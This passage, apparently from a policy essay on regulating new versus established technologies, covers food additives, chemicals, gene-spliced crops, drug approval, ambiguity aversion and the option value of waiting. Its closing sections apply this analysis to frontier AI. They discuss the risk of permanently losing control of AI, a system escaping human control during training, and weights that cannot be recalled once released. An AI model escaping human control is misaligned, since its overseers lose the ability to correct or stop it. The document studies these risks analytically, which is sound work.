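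The proposal is more lenient toward ingredients already on sale. The National Agricultural Law Center (2026) explains that companies could file a short form for these, giving the name, the use and proof of earlier sales, and that natural foods widely eaten before 1958 would need no notice. Brian Ronholm of Consumer Reports complained in Food Safety Tech's *Beltway Beat* that the rule lacks real enforcement and would not apply to chemicals already in food. The second claim goes too far, since the rule does cover existing ingredients, but a form without safety data won't show which of them are dangerous. HHS, the FDA's parent department, points to a separate process it has set up for reassessing ingredients on the market, the first systematic one in the agency's history.

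A court may strike down the rule. In 2016 the FDA said it had no express authority to require these notices, and the Congressional Research Service's *Food Additives and GRAS Substances* (2026) warns that courts may give less weight to an agency that has changed its position. The public can comment until 9 December 2026.

### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most chemicals that are not foods, drugs or pesticides. About 62,000 were already in use when the EPA drew up its first inventory, and they could stay on the market. To restrict one, the agency had to show an "unreasonable risk" and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. In the law's first forty years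 the agency restricted only a handful of existing chemicals.

Huber classed the treatment of new chemicals as screening, but it was much weaker than the screening of drugs. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before manufacture but did not have to run any tests first, and it could go ahead if the agency did nothing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of the notices included health or safety test data. EPA staff often had to guess a chemical's toxicity from similar ones. By 2016 the check had let in some 23,000 chemicals, bringing the inventory to about 85,000. Too little scrutiny of old chemicals was the larger fault here.

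Europe came closer to the pattern Huber feared. From 1981 it required companies to test new chemicals even at small volumes, while about 100,000 existing ones needed no routine tests. By 2001 companies had introduced only about 3,000 new chemicals, or about 150 a year, and the European Commission conceded that the system discouraged innovation. The American figure was nearly 600 a year, although it includes many polymers that Europe left out. Europe's REACH regulation of 2006 then required safety data for old chemicals as well as new ones, with deadlines for the old ones that ran until 2018.

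The 2016 American reform tightened the rules for both new and existing chemicals. The EPA now had to reach a decision on every new chemical before anyone could make it, whereas previously a company could go ahead if the agency did not respond. For existing chemicals, Congress dropped the least-burdensome test, told the agency to ignore cost when judging whether a risk was unreasonable, and required it to keep at least 20 high-priority chemicals under review. Each review can take up to three and a half years, so reviewing a thousand chemicals 20 at a time could take about 175 years.

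The reform led to action against some old hazards, including a 2024 ban on the last kind of asbestos still imported. It also slowed the review of new chemicals. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that, of the new-chemical reviews it examined, the EPA had finished fewer than a tenth within 90 days. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to judge each use of an existing chemical separately, which would make it harder to declare that a chemical as a whole poses an unreasonable risk.

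### Gene-spliced crops and crops bred by radiation

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Science versus Presumption in Assessing Risk*, which argues for lighter rules, gives figures for Marchant's comparison of genetic engineering with older ways of altering crops. By its count, breeders have marketed about 2,250 varieties produced with radiation or mutation-causing chemicals, and none needed formal approval first. Breeders have also crossed wheat with quackgrass, which adds tens of thousands of foreign genes. Nobody has to review the result, but splicing a single quackgrass gene into wheat would trigger an expensive series of tests. Field trials of spliced crops cost 10 to 20 times as much as trials of nearly identical conventional ones.

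Older breeding methods have caused some harm. The Institute lists two squashes, a potato and a celery that contained dangerous levels of natural toxins. However, researchers also abandoned a plan to engineer soybeans with a Brazil-nut gene because of the danger to people with nut allergies. That example supports testing any crop that contains a new protein, whatever method produced it.

European law is unusually open about favoring older methods. It exempts methods of causing mutations that have a long safety record from its rules on genetically modified organisms, and in 2018 the EU's highest court held that newer gene-editing methods don't qualify. A safety record is the kind of reason that can justify an age-based rule, since a new method can build one up. But it is a weak basis for this exemption, because a regulator can learn little from a method's record about whether a particular celery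 is toxic.

The harm from strictly regulating a genetically engineered crop depends on what the crop would do. The New Republic's *Is Nature Good?* gives the example of golden rice, which is engineered to produce a nutrient that the body turns into vitamin A. Hundreds of thousands of children die each year because they lack that vitamin. Delaying a herbicide-resistant soybean does no comparable harm. The review is sympathetic to genetic engineering, but it also says that regulating one of two similar risks may be better than regulating neither.

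### Drug approval and lost innovation

American drug law grew mainly out of disasters. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture without testing its toxicity. More than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. Drugs already on sale were exempt as long as their labels kept recommending the same uses.

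In 1962 Congress also required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA explicitly approved it.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). From the pattern of earlier years, he predicted that without the law companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year after 1962, but they introduced about 16. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly useless, and estimated that the law cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

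Peltzman was probably wrong to blame the law for the whole gap. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it also fell in Britain, where the rules were looser. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the two countries and found that new drugs per dollar of research dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. That suggests the American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, explains the rest of the decline. Britain had also tightened its rules somewhat, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

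A count of missing drugs doesn't measure how many lives they would have saved. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who popularised the term "drug lag", estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors later discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell was still right about the delay, because other drugs of the same type turned out to save lives after heart attacks.

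Later evidence comes from a 1992 law under which companies pay fees so that the FDA can hire more reviewers. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that any extra side effects led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its new deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems later. Downing and colleagues (2017) found that 71 of the 222 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety event such as a withdrawal or a serious new warning. These studies mostly concern how fast the FDA reads the evidence, not whether it demands too much. The right amount of evidence may differ by disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that the FDA's usual statistical standard is too strict for drugs against some deadly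 diseases and too lenient for some milder ones.

### Thalidomide

The best argument for screening is the case of thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By the time they linked it to birth defects in late 1961, it had harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs or died soon after birth.

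An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, at first because the safety data were inadequate and later also because of reports of nerve damage. The United States had fewer than 20 confirmed cases of birth defects from the drug, most of them from samples the company had given to doctors. West Germany had about 5,000 in four years, and the United States had more than four times as many births. At the German rate, a single year of sales could have harmed roughly 5,000 American babies.

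Thalidomide is a hard case for Huber's proposal to judge a new product against the one it would replace. The usual sedatives at the time were barbiturates, which killed many people through overdoses. Thalidomide's main selling point was that an overdose was very unlikely to be fatal. A regulator who compared the two on their known dangers would have had good reason to approve thalidomide quickly, but the harm came from a danger nobody had properly tested for.

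The thalidomide case is weaker support for the 1962 law, although it got that law passed. Kelsey stopped the drug under the 1938 safety rules. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it out, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Of the law's changes, the end of automatic approval is the one that would have helped her, because she had to keep finding reasons to restart the 60-day clock.

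### Going back over old products

Congress and the FDA have sometimes examined old products without relaxing the rules for new ones. The 1962 law applied to drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938, so the agency had expert panels assess whether they worked. By 1984 it had taken action on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, or 31 percent, ineffective. The FDA began a similar review of GRAS food ingredients in 1969. According to the Institute of Medicine, the reviewers examined 468 substances over ten years, recommended that 72 percent keep their status, and thought that only 1 percent should immediately have to meet the rules for additives. Long use seems to have been a better guide to the safety of food than to the effectiveness of drugs, perhaps because many patients recover whatever they take.

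Drugs from before 1938 were not covered by the effectiveness review. Colchicine, an old treatment for gout, was still sold without FDA approval in 2006, when the agency began pressing companies to test such drugs. One company ran a trial, won approval and a temporary monopoly in 2009, and raised the price from about 9 cents a pill to nearly $5. The trial showed that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high dose, with diarrhoea in 23 percent of patients instead of 77 percent.

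## Aversion to unknown probabilities

A regulator usually knows more about an old product than a new one, despite exceptions like colchicine. Many people have used the old product and some of their injuries are on record, while the danger of the new one has to be estimated from laboratory tests and small trials. People may reasonably want protection against the chance that the estimate is wrong. If so, premise 3 is doubtful, because new products carry an added uncertainty that justifies a stricter standard.

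Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *ambiguity*, as opposed to risk, where people know the probabilities. A *novelty premium* is the extra strictness that newness might justify. Ambiguity is a natural basis for one, because it usually shrinks as people use a product. But ambiguity doesn't depend only on a product's age, since an old chemical that nobody has tested is ambiguous too.

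### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example of ambiguity in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball, and the payoff depends on its colour.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
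| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

When Ellsberg asked people at his seminars to choose between A and B, and then between C and D, most chose A and D. Both choices sound sensible because the chances of winning are known, 30 in 90 for A and 60 in 90 for D, while the chances for B and C depend on the unknown mixture.

But no belief about the number of black balls fits both choices. Preferring A to B makes sense if you expect fewer than 30 black balls. C and D both pay on yellow, so D has the better chance only if there are more than 30. Under the leading theory of rational choice at the time, by the statistician Leonard Savage, people should ignore any outcome on which two options pay the same, so someone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself broke this rule when he faced the bets.

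Ellsberg thought that people who still made these choices after careful thought were not mistaken. He thought the same of the minority who preferred the unknown odds, so his urn example doesn't show that a regulator ought to avoid ambiguity. Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, pointed out that flipping a coin can remove the ambiguity. If you bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, your chance of winning is exactly 30 in 90, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. A regulator can't do this with a new drug, because it has no way to bet on the drug being dangerous.

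Ellsberg's bets offered only gains, but regulators also deal with losses. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, report that people often avoid ambiguous losses too, though less strongly. In one survey, 266 business owners and managers in coastal North Carolina chose between a location where experts agreed about a risk and one where they disagreed. They preferred agreement when the average risk was low, had no preference when it was about 50 percent, and preferred disagreement when it was higher. Most regulated products have a low chance of hurting any one user, so they fall in the range where people dislike ambiguity.

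### Three rules for choosing between two products

Suppose an old product harms 15 of every 1,000 users. A new product does the same job and harms between 0 and 20, with a best guess of 10.

The *expected-harm rule* compares the best guesses. Since 10 is less than 15, it picks the new product.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the *worst-case rule* in 1989. The decision maker lists all the probabilities that seem possible and gives each option a score:

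score = the highest expected harm under any probability on the list

This rule selects the option with the lowest score, so it keeps the old product, which scores 15, over the new one, which scores 20. It also explains the choices from the urn, because A and D each have a higher guaranteed chance of winning than the alternative.

The *smooth rule*, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, takes account of the whole range. It gives each possible level of harm a weight and penalises high levels more than proportionately:

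score = w₁ × f(h₁) + w₂ × f(h₂) + w₃ × f(h₃)

Here each h is a possible level of expected harm, the weights w add up to 1, and f is a curve that gets steeper as harm rises. Suppose that 0, 10 and 20 are equally likely for the new product. If f squares the harm, the new product scores (0 + 100 + 400) ÷ 3, or about 167, which is better than the old product's 225. If f raises the harm to the fourth power, the new product scores about 56,700, which is worse than the old product's score of about 50,600. If f is a straight line, the rule is the same as the expected-harm rule, and as the power increases, it approaches the worst-case rule.

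These rules imply very different novelty premiums. If the uncertainty stays at 10 in either direction, the worst-case rule accepts a new product only if its best-guess harm is below 5, a third of the old product's harm. The smooth rule with squares accepts a new product if its best-guess harm is below about 12.6.

The worst-case rule always picks an option, so it avoids Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids everything. But the choice depends entirely on the top of the range. If the worst estimate for the new product were 14, the rule would approve it, and if it were 16, the rule would reject it, whatever the best guess. Whoever decides which estimates are credible therefore decides the outcome. The rule must also be applied to old products, whose harm can be uncertain too, as it was for German coal plants. If the old product might harm anywhere from 10 to 25 people, its worst case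 is worse than the new one's, and the rule favours the new product.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose a regulator faces 100 such choices, each about a different product with 1,000 users. A regulator following the expected-harm rule approves all the new products, while one following the worst-case rule keeps all the old ones. The results depend on how the best guesses go wrong.

| Best guesses for the new products | People harmed under the expected-harm rule | People harmed under the worst-case rule |
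|---|---|---|
| Right on average, with independent errors | About 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Too low by 7 on average | About 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Right on average, but all sharing one error | 0, 1,000 or 2,000 | 1,500 |

When the errors are independent, some new products turn out worse than the old ones, but others turn out harmless. If 0, 10 and 20 injuries are equally likely for each new product, the chance that the new products injure more people in total than the old ones is less than one in a million. A regulator that follows the worst-case rule accepts about 500 extra injuries to avoid that outcome.

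The expected-harm rule does worse if the guesses are too low by more than 5 on average, and making more decisions adds to the damage. Such a bias is quite likely because companies usually test their own products. Even if the tests are honest, companies tend to submit the products that did well, some of which were lucky. But a regulator that knows the size of the bias can correct for it. If the regulator adds 7 to each guess, the expected-harm rule also keeps the old products. A novelty premium is useful when the regulator suspects a bias but can't measure it.

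A shared error might arise because all the new products passed the same test, and that test misses a certain kind of injury. Thalidomide exposed an error like this, since companies in the 1950s did not routinely test whether drugs harmed unborn babies. The average is still 1,000 injuries, so approving the new products is better if every injury counts equally. The case for refusing depends on 2,000 injuries being more than twice as bad as 1,000, perhaps because hospitals couldn't cope. That is a reason to avoid large gambles even when everyone knows the odds.

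### The dispute over rationality

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that Ellsberg's choices seem reasonable only because each bet involves a single decision. They add a second step. Suppose you prefer D to C, but you will be told whether the ball is yellow before you choose red or black as the other winning colour. If the ball is yellow, you win. If it isn't, you choose red under the worst-case rule, because its chance is at least one in three and the chance of black could be zero. You then win on yellow or red, which is bet C, even though you preferred D.

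If you expect to change your mind, you will refuse to hear about the ball, and you might even pay to avoid it. If you don't expect it, you can lose money for certain. Suppose you could have C for free, or pay $1 to choose between red and black later. You pay the dollar, planning to choose black, but then change your mind and end up with C minus a dollar. In another of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, a person's choice depends on money he has already spent and can't get back. They conclude that people who understood these consequences would be embarrassed by their original choices.

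Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that paying the dollar is irrational but defends the person who refuses to hear about the ball. In that example, hearing the news delays your final choice until your preferences have changed, without making any new bet available. If you could commit to black in advance, you would have no reason to refuse the news. Siniscalchi compares the refusal to a smoker throwing away his cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison, because an addiction has a physical cause while people can rethink how they judge odds. Siniscalchi replies that some people will rethink it and still feel the same way, and that they aren't violating any basic principle of rationality.

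This defence works better for an agency than for a gambler. An agency can commit itself by announcing, before a trial, which results will lead to approval. If it instead reapplies the worst-case rule after each result, it may abandon a sensible plan halfway through.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend ambiguity aversion differently, arguing that perfectly consistent choices can still be irrational if they rest on made-up probabilities. Their example is a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may cause others, and nobody knows how many. The official could pick a number and follow the expected-harm rule, but would struggle to defend that number to bereaved parents. Gilboa and colleagues suggest either keeping to a default,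 such as common medical practice, or planning for the worst case. They admit that neither is perfectly rational.

A default that favours current practice assumes what premise 3 contradicts. The worst-case rule doesn't automatically favour current practice, because it favours vaccinating if the virus could kill more babies than the vaccine could. Their argument is also weaker when some evidence supports the best guess, as it usually does after a drug trial.

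Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation of Ellsberg's results that supports the regulator's caution more than they intended. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so people learn to be suspicious. That habit is a mistake when nobody has tampered with Ellsberg's urn. But a company that applies for a licence often knows more than the agency and decides which products to submit, so some suspicion makes sense.

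### Viscusi and Zeckhauser on drugs

Viscusi and Zeckhauser think that the FDA is too averse to ambiguity. They start from the tendency to treat a death that a drug causes as worse than a death that it could have prevented. Someone who considers the first 1.5 times as bad would only just accept a drug that saves 15 percent of patients and kills 10 percent, but would accept it easily if they counted the deaths equally.

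When a drug's benefit and harm are both uncertain, an agency that uses a pessimistic figure for each compounds its caution. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of being worse than the agency assumes. If the two are independent, the chance that both are worse is only 1 in 400. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite research on the EPA that found that multiplying several cautious assumptions together could produce a risk estimate beyond the 99th percentile. In the long run, such an agency will approve some drugs while refusing others that are equally effective and probably safer. It also overlooks the chance to learn from an uncertain drug and withdraw it if necessary.

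Their evidence that the FDA behaves like this is thin. They rely partly on Viscusi's survey about the two CAT-scan drugs, but the respondents were 91 judges answering a hypothetical question about a company. They concede that the FDA's bias is not well documented. They do report that FDA officials they trained in decision analysis about thirty years earlier didn't rely on uncertain estimates, mainly because the officials didn't want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. That suggests fear of blame, which may lead to the same decisions as ambiguity aversion but is a worse reason for them.

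They also argue that if very few approved drugs have to come off the market, the agency is almost certainly too strict. The FDA approved 548 new drugs between 1975 and 1999, and companies withdrew 16 of them, or about 3 percent. But judging whether the FDA was too strict also requires an estimate of the effects the refused drugs would have had.

Their advice is more convincing than their diagnosis. The FDA makes many decisions about different drugs, and an error about one often has little bearing on the next. It can also compare its earlier estimates with what happened to patients and correct any bias. So for most drugs, a large novelty premium would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

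### When a premium is defensible

When a one-off decision affects a whole society, nothing later offsets a bad result, and there is no record of similar decisions to show whether the best guess was biased. If everyone relies on the same technology, one error can also harm them all at once. A regulator in this position has good reason to require that the best guess of the new option's harm be lower than the old option's harm by some margin, unless the old option's worst case is equally bad.

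The margin should be larger when credible estimates disagree more and when the worst outcome is disproportionately bad, and it should shrink as evidence comes in. Premise 3 is therefore right about most small, separate products, but it can fail for a technology that exposes everyone to the same mistake. Frontier AI may be such a technology if developers train and test their systems in similar ways, because if one company's tests miss a dangerous flaw, the others' tests could miss it too.

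## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A regulator who doesn't mind ambiguity and only wants the best result on average may still have good reason to delay a new product. If the harm is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting can be the best choice even when going ahead now would do more good than harm on average.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for the development of wild land. Suppose the authorities could keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging. If they log it and then find that people valued the forest more than the timber, they can't get the forest back. If they keep it and find the opposite, they can still log it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

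### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology gives a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it in either period causes an irreversible loss of 150. Waiting one period gives up the first benefit of 10 but may reveal whether the technology is dangerous.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Average |
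|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 10 | −140 | −5 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying now is worth 5, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. But waiting is worth 9 if it reveals whether the technology is safe, because people can then deploy it only if it is. If people learn nothing by waiting, deploying in the second period isn't worthwhile, because the single benefit of 10 is less than the average loss of 15. Waiting is then worth 0, so deploying now is better.

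*Quasi-option value* is the difference that learning makes to the value of waiting, which is 9 here. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the exact definition. Call the second-period result B₁ if the technology is in use and B₀ if it isn't, and let E stand for the average over everything that might turn out to be true:

quasi-option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

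The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth before choosing. The second is the best average result available to someone who chooses without learning it. In the example, B₀ is 0, while B₁ is 10 if the technology is safe and −140 if it is dangerous. The first term is therefore 9, and the second is 0 because B₁ averages −5. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, and it is never negative, since someone who learns the truth can always make the choice they would have made anyway.

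*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) compares quasi-option value to a tax on going ahead now. An analyst who forgets that information is coming will value waiting at 0 and approve a deployment worth 5. Subtracting a tax of 9 from the value of deploying now corrects the mistake. The tax doesn't always change the decision. If the possible loss were 100 instead of 150, deploying now would be worth 10 and would still be better than waiting after the tax.

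In the original example, waiting beats deploying now by only 4. If the delay causes lasting damage greater than 4, perhaps because a competitor takes over the market, deploying now is better. An unreliable test can also remove the advantage of waiting. Suppose testing never flags a safe technology as dangerous but has a chance m of missing a dangerous one. Waiting is then worth 9 − 14m, so it beats deploying now only if m is below about 29 percent.

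Quasi-option value is an exception to premise 3 because it weakens as a hazard ages and disappears once people have learned all they are going to learn about the hazard. Irreversibility alone is not an exception, since it is as much a reason for strictness about an old hazard as about a new one.

### When better information favours less caution

The example allows only two choices, to deploy or not. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that with an all-or-nothing choice like this, the prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. He found the same for some choices of degree, such as how much farmland to pave for highways.

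Expecting to learn more isn't always a reason to keep options open. Suppose a woman is deciding how much to save, and she expects to learn more about investment returns before she invests. She can't invest money she has already spent, so she has a reason to save more now. But the information will also make her better off, so she has less need to save. In Epstein's model, she spends more today than she would if she didn't expect to learn anything, provided her *relative risk aversion* is above 1. This number measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer.

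Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar limit for pollution. People in their model consume something useful whose damage builds up over time, as with carbon dioxide, and scientists will later learn more about how bad the damage is. The prospect of learning reduces consumption today only if people's *prudence*, which measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save, is more than twice their risk aversion. If v(c) is the wellbeing that people get from consuming an amount c, then:

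risk aversion = −v″/v′

prudence = −v‴/v″

Economists most often use utility functions in which relative risk aversion is a constant, γ. Risk aversion is then γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the theory doesn't settle the direction of learning's effect.

When Gollier and colleagues simulated the model with γ at 0.5, much better information cut the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people couldn't remove the pollution later. With γ at 2, better information raised that level if people could remove the pollution, and could raise or lower it if they couldn't. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) argues that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but it too finds exceptions when people are reluctant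 to shift consumption between periods.

These exceptions don't weaken the case for waiting to release an AI system that might kill everyone, because that decision is close to all-or-nothing. They matter more for harms that build up gradually with use, where expected progress in safety might justify using more AI today.

### Irreversible costs of precaution

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts that it can be worth paying to keep options open. But he objects, much as he does to precaution in general, that the precautions often have irreversible effects too. For example, a company that installs pollution controls can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. In a sense every choice is irreversible, because nobody can get back the time it took.

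Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the serious risks are often all on one side. Saving energy, for example, would avoid the need for many offshore oil wells without appreciable risk. This is a good answer where such an alternative exists, but it doesn't help with a technology that might prevent deaths nothing else could.

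A more general reply is that the calculation can include irreversible losses on both sides. In the two-period example, people never recover the 10 they give up by waiting, and waiting is still better. Sunstein similarly thinks that everything depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, and that the irreversible losses from climate change justify a good deal of irreversible spending to reduce it. So his objection defeats a rule that forbids anything irreversible, but it doesn't refute the argument from quasi-option value.

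### What a delay to AI would teach

Some AI researchers expect to learn a great deal from a delay. In Axios' *First look* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. His co-author Thomas Larsen would like development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

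Waiting may not help much by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two states racing to build AGI, assumes that a longer wait means more safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats whether it does as the main unknown. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, researching stronger systems and researching safety. A pause helps only if safety research during that time leads to better protection. If the company spends the pause serving customers, it learns nothing about safety, and the system already in use stays dangerous throughout.

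Gan supposes that a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI at roughly 1 percent. Without new safety research, the risk from the final system would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. That would take about 17 months if all the computing power went to safety and each halving took 2.9 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and Gan allows another 12 months before a rival catches up, for a total of 30. The plan therefore fails if safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as assumed.

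The company also needs time and computing power to build the stronger systems, so a workable plan requires research to be somewhat more productive than this minimum. One such plan would reduce the total chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two. The 75 percent figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Kokotajlo, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Even if both assumptions are right, 8 percent is far above what a supporter of strict risk tolerance would accept.

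Safety research of this kind makes a system less dangerous, whereas waiting in the two-period example only lets people learn whether it is dangerous. A large enough reduction in danger can also justify a delay. If a period of research lowered the 10 percent chance of danger without showing whether the system was dangerous, the chance would have to fall below about 3.3 percent for the delay to be better than deploying now.

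Some information may be available only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of drilling a well to find out how much oil is there, whereas biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. Researchers can test an AI system and study its inner workings before release, but some of its effects will appear only when people use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) suggests that companies considering AI start with a small trial. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its business, while it can learn something from a trial without fully committing. Developers could learn from a limited release of a frontier system in the same way, provided that a failure would stay small.

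### Can anyone undo a deployment?

A company can usually switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one after publishing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to copy. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to have a safe means of shutdown, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, consider its effectiveness debatable. They argue that because an AI catastrophe would be irreversible, international law already obliges governments to act before scientists agree on how likely it is.

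Even if engineers can shut a system down, society may be unwilling to, because many people may depend on it by the time its dangers are clear. Wansley described the same problem with fracking. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the best-known statement of the problem to the historian David Collingridge, and argues that it is real but often manageable. Regulators have controlled nuclear power and aviation well, partly because the dangers are concentrated in standardised equipment run by skilled organisations. They have had more trouble with technologies whose uses are diffuse and hard to define, and general-purpose AI is more like these.

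The irreversible step may also come before release. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of using it. If a system could escape human control during training, a rule like Russell's, which requires proof of safety before deployment, would apply too late.

### Lives lost by waiting

The case against a long delay is strongest if advanced AI would save very large numbers of lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only people who are already alive are counted. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before fully deploying it. *A simple model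 of AGI deployment risk* also finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

Rough arithmetic shows where such figures come from. About 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8 billion, die each year. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Another year of delay then saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the chance starts at 10 percent and each year of research halves it, the best plan is to wait three years and then go ahead with a risk of 1.25 percent, because a fourth year would lower the risk by only about 0.6 points.

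Getting the risk below one in a million would take another fourteen years. About 840 million people would die in that time, whereas the risk removed amounts to 100 million expected deaths. This is a serious problem for strict risk tolerance for AI, and it doesn't assume that the initial risk is small.

But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the best delay is seven years and the remaining risk is less than one in a thousand. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. Someone who gives a trillion future people the same weight as people alive today would wait ten years and accept a risk of about one in 10,000. To justify waiting until the risk is below one in a million, they would have to count about 80 trillion future people. Some philosophers expect the future to contain far more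 people than that, while others think people who will never exist have no claim on us. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that finding the best timing overall would require considering factors he leaves out.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no say in whether a company takes the risk. That is a reason to let the public decide how much risk to accept, though the public might choose to go ahead with AI development.

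These calculations assume that everyone waits together. Gan cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A country that waits alone for much longer than that may lose the benefits of going first and still face the danger from a less careful rival's system. A ten-year delay would therefore require an agreement between the two countries.

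## Short safety records and tolerances that relax with experience

People also learn about a new technology by using it, and each year without a disaster is some evidence that it is safe. A regulator could therefore start with a strict tolerance and relax it as the record grows. How fast to relax it depends on how strong that evidence is, and most people overestimate its strength.

### What a clean record proves

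Suppose a machine has a chance p of failing each time it runs, and it has run n times without a failure. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make the record surprising, which statisticians usually take to mean less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n.

Thirty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 10 percent, and 3,000 show that it is probably below one in 1,000. It takes about three million runs without a failure to show that the rate is probably below one in a million. A single failure in n runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

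Many safety limits are too strict for any safety record to confirm. Confirming the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would take three billion hours without one. A fleet of 500 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 2,000 years to accumulate that many. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and use those rates to calculate how often the whole aircraft would. They assess reactors against accident goals in much the same way.

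The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent, that later runs will resemble earlier ones, and that somebody would notice a failure.

### Two hazards with the same average risk

A short safety record is compatible with a wide range of failure rates. An uncertain failure rate can be better than a known rate equal to its average, so a short record doesn't necessarily count against a new technology.

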